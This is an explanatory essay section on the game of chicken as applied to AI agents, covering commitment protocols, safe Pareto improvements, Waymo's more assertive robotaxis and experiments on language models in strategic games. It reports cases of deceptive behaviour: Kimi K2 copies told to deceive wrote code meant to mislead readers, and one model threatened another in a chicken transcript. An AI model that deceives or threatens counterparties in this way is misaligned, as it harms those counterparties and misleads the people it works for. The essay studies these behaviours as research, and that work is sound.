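Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) warn in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that a referee who runs such a device can steer the players towards one equilibrium, or take bribes without anyone being able to prove it. On blockchains, the operators who order transactions can see other people's commitments and insert their own just before or after them.

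Two programs that can exchange messages can toss a coin without a referee.

1. Each program picks 0 or 1 at random and attaches a long random string to it.
2. Each sends the other a *hash* of the result, a short fingerprint that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse or to match with a different original.
3. Once both hashes have arrived, each program reveals its number and its string, and the other checks them against the hash.
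4. If the two numbers add up to an even number, Alice goes straight and Bob swerves. If the sum is odd, they do the opposite.

If either Alice or Bob picks a number at random, the sum is equally likely to be even or odd whatever the other picks, so one honest side is enough to make the toss fair. Without the random string, Bob could hash both possible numbers and see which one matched Alice's hash. Each program should also include its own name in what it hashes. Otherwise one could send back a copy of the other's hash, wait for the other to reveal, and then reveal the same number, which would make the sum even every time.

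The program that reveals second learns the result first and may refuse to go on. Suppose Alice reveals and Bob sees he has lost. If a refusal leads to another toss, he can refuse until he wins. If it means both swerve, he reveals only when he has won, so he averages 0.5 and Alice averages −0.5. If it counts as a loss, he gains nothing by refusing.

That last rule requires the programs to agree on whether Bob refused. If he has won but his message gets lost, Alice's program treats his silence as a refusal and both go straight. When 1% of such messages go missing, each driver's payoff averages about −0.05, half their loss in the mixed equilibrium.

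In a program game, the designers don't need hashes. Each writes a random 0 or 1 into their program, and each program adds its own number to the one it reads in the other's text. Neither designer sees the other's program before submitting, so neither can choose a number to control the sum.

### When one side refuses the lottery

A lottery alone does not stop a designer from submitting Always Straight. If Bob's program tosses a coin with any program willing to do so and makes the best reply to all others, Always Straight gets 1 against it, while a program that accepts the toss averages 0. The lottery therefore needs a reply to programs that refuse it that leaves their designers no better off than accepting would.

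Bob's program can use the coin to produce such a reply. If the other side won't take part, the program can toss its own coin and go straight when it wins, even against Always Straight. The opponent then averages −4.5, although, as with any partial refusal, going straight slightly more than one time in eleven would be enough.

### Taking turns

Drivers who meet repeatedly can alternate, with Alice going straight in odd rounds and Bob in even ones, so that each gets 1 and −1 in turn. Neither gains by breaking the pattern in any round, because each round's outcome is an equilibrium of the single game. Turn-taking therefore works even in a round that both know is the last, whereas mutual swerving breaks down there because a driver who goes straight can't be punished afterwards.

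Turn-taking needs no random signal, and each side can see whether the other is keeping to it. But it gives each side only the average of the payoffs for winning and yielding. In Aumann's game that average is 4.5, compared with 6 each when both swerve.

The drivers also have to settle who goes first. They could both choose at random until exactly one of them goes straight, and alternate from then on.

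| Chance that each goes straight | Average rounds until exactly one does | Average number of crashes on the way |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 5.6 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.5 |

A joint coin toss settles it at once, and the drivers need only one.

One driver may try to take every turn. Suppose Bob goes straight when it is Alice's turn and they crash, which leaves him 9 worse off than if he had yielded. If Alice gives way from then on, he gains 2 each time he takes one of her turns, so five of those turns make up for the crash. The longer they expect to keep meeting, the more tempting this is. If Alice keeps taking her turns, he loses another 9 each time he challenges her, but each crash also leaves her 11 worse off than if he had yielded. When a crash is 1,000 times as bad as losing face, Bob needs to take 500 of her turns to come out ahead.

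### Improvements that don't depend on who would have won

Drivers who both expect to win have no reason to accept a coin toss or to take turns. Suppose Alice and Bob each believe that they would win three-quarters of the time and yield the rest. Each then expects 0.5 from playing and 0 from a coin toss, so neither will agree to the toss, even though they can't both be right. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that a driver who doesn't expect to win has reason to pretend to, in order to claim that the other should swerve.

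Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) proposed a way round this disagreement. In their setting, people send representatives, whose judgement they trust, to play a game for them. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves everyone at least as well off however the representatives would have played. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two countries on the brink of war. The countries could avoid the fighting by agreeing to a lottery that gives each the disputed territory with the same probability that it would have won the war. They would first have to agree on those probabilities.

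Sauerberg and Oesterheld's method doesn't require the players to agree on probabilities. The players first play a *token game*, in which each privately writes down a move, and then both reveal their moves. A binding agreement fixes the real outcome for each pair of token moves. In their example, a chicken game, the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never concede without an agreement, because swerving is always better, but conceding makes a larger total available for the two to share.

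| Moves in the token game | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| One goes straight, the other swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first driver writes "straight" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8. Every payoff under the agreement is half the original plus 2.5, so the drivers face the same choice on a different scale and should play as they would have without the agreement. No outcome is worse for either driver and most are better, so both can sign without first settling who would have won.

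In ordinary symmetric chicken, three of the four outcomes already have the highest possible total payoff, so side payments can't raise one driver's payoff in any of them without lowering the other's. Improving only the crash outcome would change the payoff scale and give both drivers a reason to go straight more often.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld get round this by bringing in an outside bettor. With the standard payoffs, the drivers agree that if both write "straight", both will swerve instead and each will pay the bettor 10. The payment hurts them as much as the crash would, so their incentives stay the same. If they play the mixed equilibrium, both write "straight" 1% of the time, so the bettor's chance to collect 20 is worth 0.2. The bettor pays each driver 0.1 in advance for it, which raises a driver's average payoff from −0.1 to 0.

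The scheme works only if the bettor can't influence the drivers and neither driver learns the price before they play. It also requires a payment that the drivers dislike as much as a crash, which is possible when the crash stands for a failed business deal but hardly possible when it stands for death or nuclear war.

### Programs that renegotiate a crash

A designer can also write the improvement into a program. DiGiovanni and colleagues start with any program, which they call the default, and add a procedure around it.

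1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, run the default against it.
2. If it does, work out what the two defaults would do to each other.
3. If the result is inefficient, look up a replacement that is at least as good for both sides, and check whether the other program has picked the same one.
4. Play the replacement if the two match, and the default outcome if they don't.

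Suppose both defaults are Always Straight. If both programs replace a crash with mutual swerving, each designer gets 0 instead of −10. But if one program replaces it with mutual swerving and the other with a coin toss over who swerves, the replacements don't match and the cars crash, although each designer would have averaged 0 if both programs had used either replacement.

An improved version lets each program announce a set of replacements it would accept. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap, meaning one where neither side can do better without the other doing worse. The designers don't have to bargain over this rule, because each can adjust their program's set to compensate if the rule favours the other side.

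In chicken, each designer could accept any replacement that gives the other side no more than some limit. The table shows the results when the two defaults would lead to a crash, with Alice's payoff first.

| | Bob lets Alice have up to −1 | Bob lets Alice have up to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice lets Bob have up to −1** | −1, −1 | 0, −1 |
| **Alice lets Bob have up to 0** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Each designer's payoff here depends only on the other's limit, so being generous doesn't lower it, though it could against a more accommodating opponent. If Bob would let Alice have 1, she gets 1 by holding him to −1. If she lets him have 0, the shared rule might pick mutual swerving, leaving her with 0. She therefore has a reason not to offer him more than −1, but no reason to offer him less.

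DiGiovanni and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under certain assumptions, no designer loses by accepting enough replacements to guarantee each side the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. They also show that the programs can't always do better, because designers may hold beliefs that give them no reason to offer more.

In chicken, the lowest efficient payoff is −1, which the driver who yields gets, so the guarantee limits the loss from a clash to 1 instead of 10. A program that always swerves also never gets less than −1, but a renegotiation program can still win against opponents that yield. The guarantee doesn't apply against an opponent that doesn't renegotiate, so a plain Always Straight still makes the default yield or crash. The guarantee also doesn't rule out crashes, since no single outcome gives both drivers −1. The programs could average −1 each with a shared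 lottery that sometimes ends in a crash, or they could both swerve and each give up something worth 1.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that designers submit their programs independently, know all the payoffs, and can check exactly how the other program would respond to different opponents. It also assumes that an indifferent designer will accept more replacements rather than fewer. The most doubtful assumption is that no designer expects their program's willingness to renegotiate to make opponents bargain harder.

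Suppose Alice's program offers the fallback of −1 each to any program that renegotiates, and Bob knows this. Let *p* be the chance that her default goes straight. Without the fallback, he goes straight only if *p* is below 10%. With it, going straight is worth 1 − 2*p* to him and swerving is worth −*p*, so her offer makes going straight his better choice unless her default is certain to go straight too.

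An online summary of the result opens with a correction that calls the original argument for this assumption "pretty questionable" and credits the objection to Lukas Finnveden. The proposed repair is for Alice to offer the fallback only if Bob's program doesn't take advantage of the offer. Bob then has no reason to bargain harder, because he would lose the fallback. The correction describes this repair as promising but unproven.

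The repair depends on comparing what Bob's program demands with what it would have demanded otherwise, and there is more than one way to compare them. In DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026, an agent demands 60% of a prize whether or not its opponent renegotiates, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that the opponent wouldn't. The agent passes one test, because it treats renegotiators no more harshly than others, but fails another, because the prospect of renegotiation has made it demand more from everyone. It will therefore clash more often with opponents that don't renegotiate. Researchers haven't settled whether an agent should have to pass both tests.

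### Withdrawing commitments that clash

Two drivers may commit at nearly the same moment, before news of one commitment reaches the other driver. The online proposal *Boomerang* would give them time to notice the conflict. Everyone would publish commitments through a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, that records when each one arrived.

- A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and its owner can withdraw it until then.
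- Before the delay ends, the owner sends in a hash of the final decision, and reveals the decision afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.
- A decision may depend on someone else's only if the other commitment becomes binding first.

In the proposal's example, Alice throws out her steering wheel one second into the race. Bob, who hasn't seen this, throws out his a second later. Each wheel comes back after a one-minute delay, and its owner has a last chance to catch it. Bob's hidden decision is to withdraw if Alice doesn't, and Alice's is to keep her commitment. When they reveal these decisions, Alice goes straight and Bob swerves. Bob could still insist on going straight, but he would gain nothing, because both know that Alice's commitment becomes binding first.

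A fourth rule allows an earlier commitment to depend on a later one if both owners agree, which lets them improve on a hasty result. In the example, a driver who wins gets 10 and one who yields gets −20, because swerving means driving into a shrubbery. Bob offers to stop his car, declare Alice the winner and pay her 1 if she stops too. She then gets 11 instead of 10, and he gets −1 instead of −20.

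*Boomerang* prevents the crash but still rewards the driver who commits first, so each driver has a reason to commit as early as possible. A lottery could remove part of this reward. If the system drew lots between clashing commitments that arrived within the same minute, committing a second earlier would no longer give a driver an advantage.

The harder problem is getting everyone to use the system. One commenter objected that Alice would rather make a commitment she can't withdraw, outside the protocol. Another replied that she loses nothing by using it, because her commitment still becomes binding before Bob's. This is true if Bob uses it too, but if he has already bound himself elsewhere, her place in the queue doesn't help her. *Boomerang* also lists ways to cheat. A driver could announce a decision publicly and pay a reliable third party to submit the hash, or build a reputation for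 never withdrawing.

DiGiovanni describes a related difficulty outside such a system. Two AIs might each commit to demanding 60% of something but promise to back down if their demands turn out to clash. Each may then expect the other to exploit the promise by demanding more, and so commit unconditionally instead.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda

DiGiovanni's agenda sets out the plans of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group that studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. It starts from the view that capable systems will probably adopt safe Pareto improvements on their own, unless they or their developers first make a commitment that rules out such improvements.

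It gives an example involving a *surrogate goal*, an idea Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2016. An agent with a surrogate goal cares about something harmless as well as what it really values, and gives in equally readily to threats against either. If the harmless target is slightly easier to attack, a threatener is better off threatening that, and carrying out the threat does no real damage. Developers might sensibly forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, but then it couldn't adopt a surrogate goal if it faced a conflict when no human could be reached.

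The Center plans to test whether current AI models recommend commitments that would rule out such agreements. It also wants to determine when an agent that could refuse an agreement would still choose to join, including when the two sides commit at different times. Finally, it is preparing for AI systems to do more of the research, although DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas.

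A later post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists three reasons an agent might refuse. Joining could encourage others to demand more, it could affect how aggressive the agent appears, and the two sides might insist on different improvements. The last reason repeats the drivers' original problem with less at stake, because each proposed improvement is at least as good for both sides as the clash it would replace.

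## Machines built to give way

Designers often have good reasons to build a machine that yields. A driverless car has to stop for anyone in its path, and companies train language models to be helpful to the people they deal with. Their source code is usually secret, but such machines can still be readable, because people learn of their caution from the law, the maker's promises or experience.

### Pedestrians and cars that have to stop

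A pedestrian who wants to cross in front of an approaching car is playing a version of chicken. Each would rather go first, and a collision is the worst result for both. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse how this changes when the car drives itself. A human driver may be distracted, drunk or in a hurry, so the pedestrian can't count on the car stopping. A driverless car avoids risk by design, so the pedestrian can step out and expect it to stop.

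The pedestrian gets to go first despite having far more to lose in a collision. Suppose being hit is 1,000 times as bad for the pedestrian as losing a turn. Then, as when facing a leader who might be mad, the pedestrian does better to wait if the chance that the car won't stop is above 0.1%. That means waiting for a human driver who fails to stop 5% of the time, but crossing in front of a car that always stops.

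Pedestrians also have to know which cars are driverless. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that Millard-Ball expected the technology to arrive gradually, so people unsure who was driving might keep waiting at the kerb. In the example above, if nobody can tell which cars are driverless, stepping out is worth the risk only when more than 98% of them are. If people can recognise a driverless car, they can step out in front of the first one they meet.

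According to UC Santa Cruz, where Millard-Ball worked at the time, the model suggests that pedestrians may take over streets in dense neighbourhoods and that the cars may be so slow in city traffic that fewer people want them. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a Planetizen article adapted from the paper, Millard-Ball writes that cities could respond by removing crosswalks, fencing off the pavement and punishing jaywalkers to protect traffic speeds, or by turning more streets over to pedestrians.

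Not every pedestrian who makes a driverless car stop is exploiting it. UCLA Luskin's *Millard-Ball on Programming Autonomous Vehicles for Safety* summarises a podcast on which Millard-Ball pointed out that the car is legally supposed to yield. A car that always stops at a crosswalk therefore gives pedestrians the right of way they already have by law. Its caution is a weakness only against people who step out where they have no right of way, or who hold it up longer than they need to.

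### How Waymo made its cars more assertive

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a similar problem with other drivers. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes Waymo's cars as once the most polite on the streets of San Francisco. A Waymo that reached a stop sign at the same time as another car waited. A driver trying to get around a left-turning car could rely on a Waymo to let them in.

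The company then set out to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told the Journal that this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that cars become disruptive when they are too passive. Residents noticed cars slowing at stop signs without fully stopping. Futurism, summarising the Journal's report, also listed illegal U-turns, aggressive lane changes and running red lights.

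Katherine Bindley, who wrote the Journal's article, said in a public radio interview (KRWG, 2025) that Waymo denied setting out to make its cars bend the rules. At the time, California police couldn't ticket a driverless car, though the law was due to change. Fines help keep human drivers from being too assertive, so Waymo had more freedom than they did.

These accounts come from a newspaper and a company, and they don't show how often people took advantage of the cars. Some of the trouble had nothing to do with other people's strategy, even where a bolder car would have done better. One passenger had avoided taking Waymos downtown after being stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture.

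The cautious cars had a very good safety record. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* cites a reinsurer's finding that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with recent cars with advanced driver assistance, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. These figures don't compare Waymo's cars before and after they became more assertive, so they can't show how that change affected safety.

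The most serious problem of late 2025 concerned school buses. According to a recall report filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus on 22 September, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Engineers studying a rise in such events found the cause in October, and on 30 October the company decided to send out a fix without waiting for its next regular software release. The exhibits in a complaint filed at the CPUC (2026), which regulates robotaxi services in California, include a January report that federal investigators were looking into the school bus incidents, and another report about a Waymo that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

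The timing alone doesn't show that the push for assertiveness caused either problem. But both involve children, who are among the people an assertive car can't deter, because assertiveness helps only when the other side is paying attention. A driver at a stop sign can see that a Waymo is about to go first and wait for it, but a child running to a bus may not look.

### Language models playing chicken

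Researchers can test language models directly by giving them the payoffs. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had five models play a single round of chicken with the standard payoffs. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points, and the model replied with a probability for each action. With no other information, most of the models gave swerving a probability of about 90%, as in the mixed equilibrium.

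The researchers then told the models how similar the other player's reasoning was to their own, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Almost any figure made most of the models swerve more often, usually every time. At 0%, however, Google's Gemini swerved 70% of the time and its smaller model Gemma never swerved. They reasoned that a completely different player would not make the same choice, so going straight was safe. Anthropic's Claude swerved 70% to 90% of the time when the similarity was below 80%.

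| What the model does | Payoff against a model that does the same | Payoff to an opponent that always goes straight | Model's payoff against that opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight 10% of the time | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.9 |
| Always swerves | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Two models that always swerve do slightly better together than two that randomise. But being told about the similarity led most of the models to switch from randomising, which nobody could exploit, to always swerving, which any opponent could exploit.

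It is also an overreaction by Kundu and colleagues' proposed standard. In their equilibrium, an agent considering a change of strategy assumes that the other will make the same change with probability *b*, the degree of similarity. With the standard payoffs, each agent goes straight with probability (1 − *b*)/(10(1 + *b*)), which is 10% if the players are unrelated, 3.3% if they are 50% similar and zero only if they are identical. Gemini and Claude even responded to similarity scores that were random noise, so an opponent might get them to yield by claiming to resemble them and then going straight.

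In another set of experiments, giving way was the better choice. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, matched ten open models against each other in single rounds of chicken, running each match 300 times. The 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite model dared, or went straight, in 96% of rounds and had the lowest average score of the ten, 69.6 out of 100. The 3-billion and 30-billion versions never dared and had the two highest scores, 87.5 and 87.3.

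Daring scored badly because the opposing models also dared fairly often. If they had all swerved, the daring model would have come first. Opponents could not exploit the cautious models, because matches were anonymous and lasted one round. An operator who knew that the other side always used the 3-billion version could do better by sending the 8-billion one.

Learning this may not require access to the code. Mammadli and colleagues also tested programs that choose which model to send into each of 300 rounds. The best of these used a simple method that learns only from the results of earlier rounds, although it did worse than the best single model. Such comparisons are noisy. In these experiments, the share of differences between models that a statistical test could detect kept rising until about 150 runs per match. Kundu and colleagues collected ten answers per question, but each answer was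 a probability, which carries more information than a single move.

When models play repeatedly and can talk, the ones that yield may object. A transcript in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) shows three models playing chicken with each other. If both players in a pair swerve, each gets 6, and if only one swerves, it gets 2 and the other gets 7. After three rounds, a player that had gone straight against the others led 40 points to 28. Another player then warned the leader that both opponents would go straight against it unless it promised to swerve. Carrying out this threat would also hurt the players making it, so the leader had some reason to doubt it. A single transcript can't show whether such threats usually work.

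### Bargaining, and how models treat a bully

Caution is common among models from different companies. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* tested 25 models in 38 games, including two versions of chicken. Twenty of the models chose the risky option in fewer than 9% of rounds.

The same models were less uniform when they bargained. In one game, two players each demand a share of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100. Anthropic's models demanded between 32 and 41 tokens, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more. Two models that demand 32 and 41 leave 27 tokens unclaimed, and an opponent that expects a demand of 32 can take 68. But a modest demand also protects against greedy opponents. If more than 20% of opponents ask for 60 and the rest ask for 50, asking for 40 earns more on average than asking for 50.

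A model that is accommodating in one kind of game isn't necessarily accommodating in another. Models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less when bargaining. Many of the cooperative models also stopped cooperating as soon as the other side did. The table shows how often some of them cooperated in the study's cooperation games, depending on their opponent's previous move.

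| Model | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Only Llama cooperated more with opponents that had just defected, so an opponent that learned this could profit by defecting. The other models rarely or never rewarded a bully. This is limited reassurance about chicken, where retaliating means crashing.

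Companies also change their models often, which makes the models' behavior harder to predict. OpenAI's small models cooperated 50.3% of the time in an early version and 1.5% in a later one, while Google's went from 8.3% to 56.8%. An opponent that relied on its knowledge of an old version could be badly wrong about the new one. For the same reason, these results may not apply to the strongest models now available.

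Simulated international crises are harder to compare with chicken. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), leading models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In one scenario, the model is told that losing means the end of its government, the imprisonment or execution of its leader and the end of national independence. If yielding is that bad, it may be no better than a war. A model that refuses to back down in this scenario might still swerve in chicken, where a player loses 1 by yielding and 10 by crashing.

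### Programs that language models write

Language models can also write the programs that play on someone's behalf, which brings the theory of program games closer to practice. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models read strategic code. They gave the models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the code with a meaningless string.

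In chicken, committing against a responder that goes straight by default beats the mixed equilibrium only if the responder is right at least 90% of the time, so a responder that is right 88% of the time would fall just short. However, a language model would probably detect a program like Always Straight more than 88% of the time, because it is much easier to recognise than most of the 239 programs.

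Next, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting coins and hurt the other player by taking coins of that player's colour. In each of ten stages, a copy could read its opponent's program from the previous stage before writing a new one. The researchers gave the copies one of three goals: to maximise their score, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to use deception where it helped.

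All three kinds did best against opponents that had promised not to exploit anyone. The exploitation was moderate, though, because the honest copies wrote defences into their programs. Only the deceptive copies often wrote code meant to mislead the reader, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. In simulated evolution, where successful types became more common, the pure score maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of either honest or deceptive copies could last.

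Neither game is chicken, and the difference matters for the honest copies, whose programs mostly ended up copying the opponent's last move. In chicken, copying an opponent that has just gone straight leads to a crash if the opponent goes straight again.

### Steering an opponent that learns

A machine that adapts to its opponents can lose in chicken even if it started with no tendency to yield. Suppose Alice goes straight with probability *a* and Bob, the machine, with probability *b*. Bob's average payoff is *b* − *a* − 10*ab*, which changes with *b* at the rate 1 − 10*a*. If he learns by taking small steps towards a higher payoff, he will go straight more often when Alice does so less than 10% of the time, and less often when she does so more than that. Alice can therefore teach him to swerve by staying above 10%.

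A learner that takes this into account has a lasting advantage. If Alice chooses the strategy that will be best after Bob's next step, going straight has an extra benefit for her because it increases Bob's step towards swerving. If Bob's step is *η* times the rate above, the extra benefit is 10*η*(1 + 10*a*), which is always positive. At the mixed equilibrium, a simple learner has no reason to change its strategy, but Alice does, and Bob then adapts to her.

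If both learners anticipate each other in this way, the point at which neither changes is a probability of going straight above 10%. When *η* is 0.01, it is 12.5%, and each learner expects −0.16 instead of −0.1. That point is also unstable, so a small difference between the learners is enough for one to go straight more often and push the other towards swerving. This is consistent with the 2020 experiments, in which learners that could predict each other often ended up with one yielding.

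Researchers call this *opponent shaping*. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced an early method, which adjusted the numerical parameters of neural networks. In newer work, language models adapt by rewriting code that others can read. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), one model reads the other's current program and writes the best reply to it, using test results to correct its mistakes. The other model then does the same.

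This procedure quickly found the best joint outcome in three simple games where both players always receive the same payoff, but it was unstable in a harder task where two players had to move around a grid and collect food together. Lin and colleagues justify letting the players read each other's programs on the grounds that nobody has a reason to deceive in cooperative settings. In chicken, the same procedure would favour whichever player happened to start by going straight. If Bob's first program goes straight, the best reply Alice's model can write is a program that swerves, and Bob then has no reason to change his.

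Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment suggests that models writing programs could be steered in this way. After the first stage, fewer than 10% of the copies' strategy changes were unrelated to what their opponent had done. A copy that knew this could design its current program to influence the next program it would face. The deceptive copies' misleading code may have been partly an attempt at this, but it did not earn them much.

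A few stubborn agents can also steer a whole group. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 24 agents had agreed on a name for something. Six agents then used a different name and never switched, and after 162 interactions their name had replaced the old one. Whenever one of the six and an adaptable agent used different names, only the adaptable one might change. This was a single run of one model in a game where everyone wants to agree. Agents have more reason to be stubborn in chicken, because the stubborn side also wins a better payoff.

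### Deferring to overseers and deferring to rivals

So far, giving way has meant yielding to the opponent in the game. Many people also want machines to defer to their *overseers*, the people responsible for them, for instance by accepting correction or letting themselves be shut down. A machine can defer to its overseers without yielding to opponents. Always Straight, for example, never yields to an opponent, but its designer can rewrite it at any time before the game.

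Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that an agent negotiating contracts shouldn't split the difference if a better deal is available, and that a customer service agent shouldn't bend the company's returns policy for an unusually persistent caller. In both cases, conceding would mean failing whoever the agent works for.

Waymo's cars show that one system can be firm with rivals and still obey its owner. The company made them less deferential to other drivers by changing their software, and it corrected their behaviour around school buses the same way. Experiments on language models also suggest that giving way isn't a single trait, since models that cooperated more didn't bargain more softly, and versions of the same model ranged from never daring to almost always daring. But none of these experiments measured how the models treated their overseers, so they are only indirect evidence that training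 could produce deference to overseers without deference to rivals.

However, overseers who can intervene may weaken a machine's bargaining position. A counterparty can ask the overseer to make the machine yield, just as the seller in Schelling's example could pay the third party to cancel the buyer's bet. The counterparty may also impersonate the overseer, so the machine needs a way of receiving orders that its opponents can't use.

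In chicken, a machine can have an overseer without becoming an easy target. Suppose Alice's machine goes straight, and Bob expects her to step in and make it swerve with probability *v* if he doesn't yield. Standing firm is worth 11*v* − 10 to him and yielding is worth −1, so he stands firm only if *v* is above 9/11, or about 82%. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as losing face, he does so only if *v* is above 99.8%. An overseer can therefore prevent most crashes without encouraging opponents to cause them. But if Bob is certain that Alice will step in, he will stand firm.

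### When caution is worth keeping

There is a strong argument for making driverless cars cautious, even if some people exploit that caution, because not everyone can be deterred. If hitting someone is a million times as bad as losing a turn, a car that never stops for people who step out is better than one that always stops only if fewer than one in a million pedestrians would step out anyway. Children, drunk people and people looking at their phones are much more common than that.

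Refusing to yield only sometimes won't help the car either, because a company that programmed its cars to hit pedestrians, even very rarely, would be planning to kill people. The car can save time more safely by being assertive towards drivers at a stop sign, where speeds are low and either car can still brake.

Other restraints can stop people from taking advantage of a cautious machine. A pedestrian who blocks a car can face legal penalties, and the car's cameras may record who did it. In repeated dealings, the side that keeps giving way can stop cooperating, as most of the models in the prisoner's dilemma did. These restraints are weakest when opponents are anonymous and meet the machine only once. They are also weak when the opponent is software, because its owner can test it against a publicly available model thousands of times before using it in a real negotiation.

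In most negotiations, the worst outcome is no deal, which is often only slightly worse than accepting a bad offer. A purchasing agent that walks away from an excessive price may lose a few dollars' worth of benefit, so it can be much firmer than a car. It can refuse any price above a fixed limit, as Schelling's house buyer did, and still let its owner change the limit before the next negotiation.
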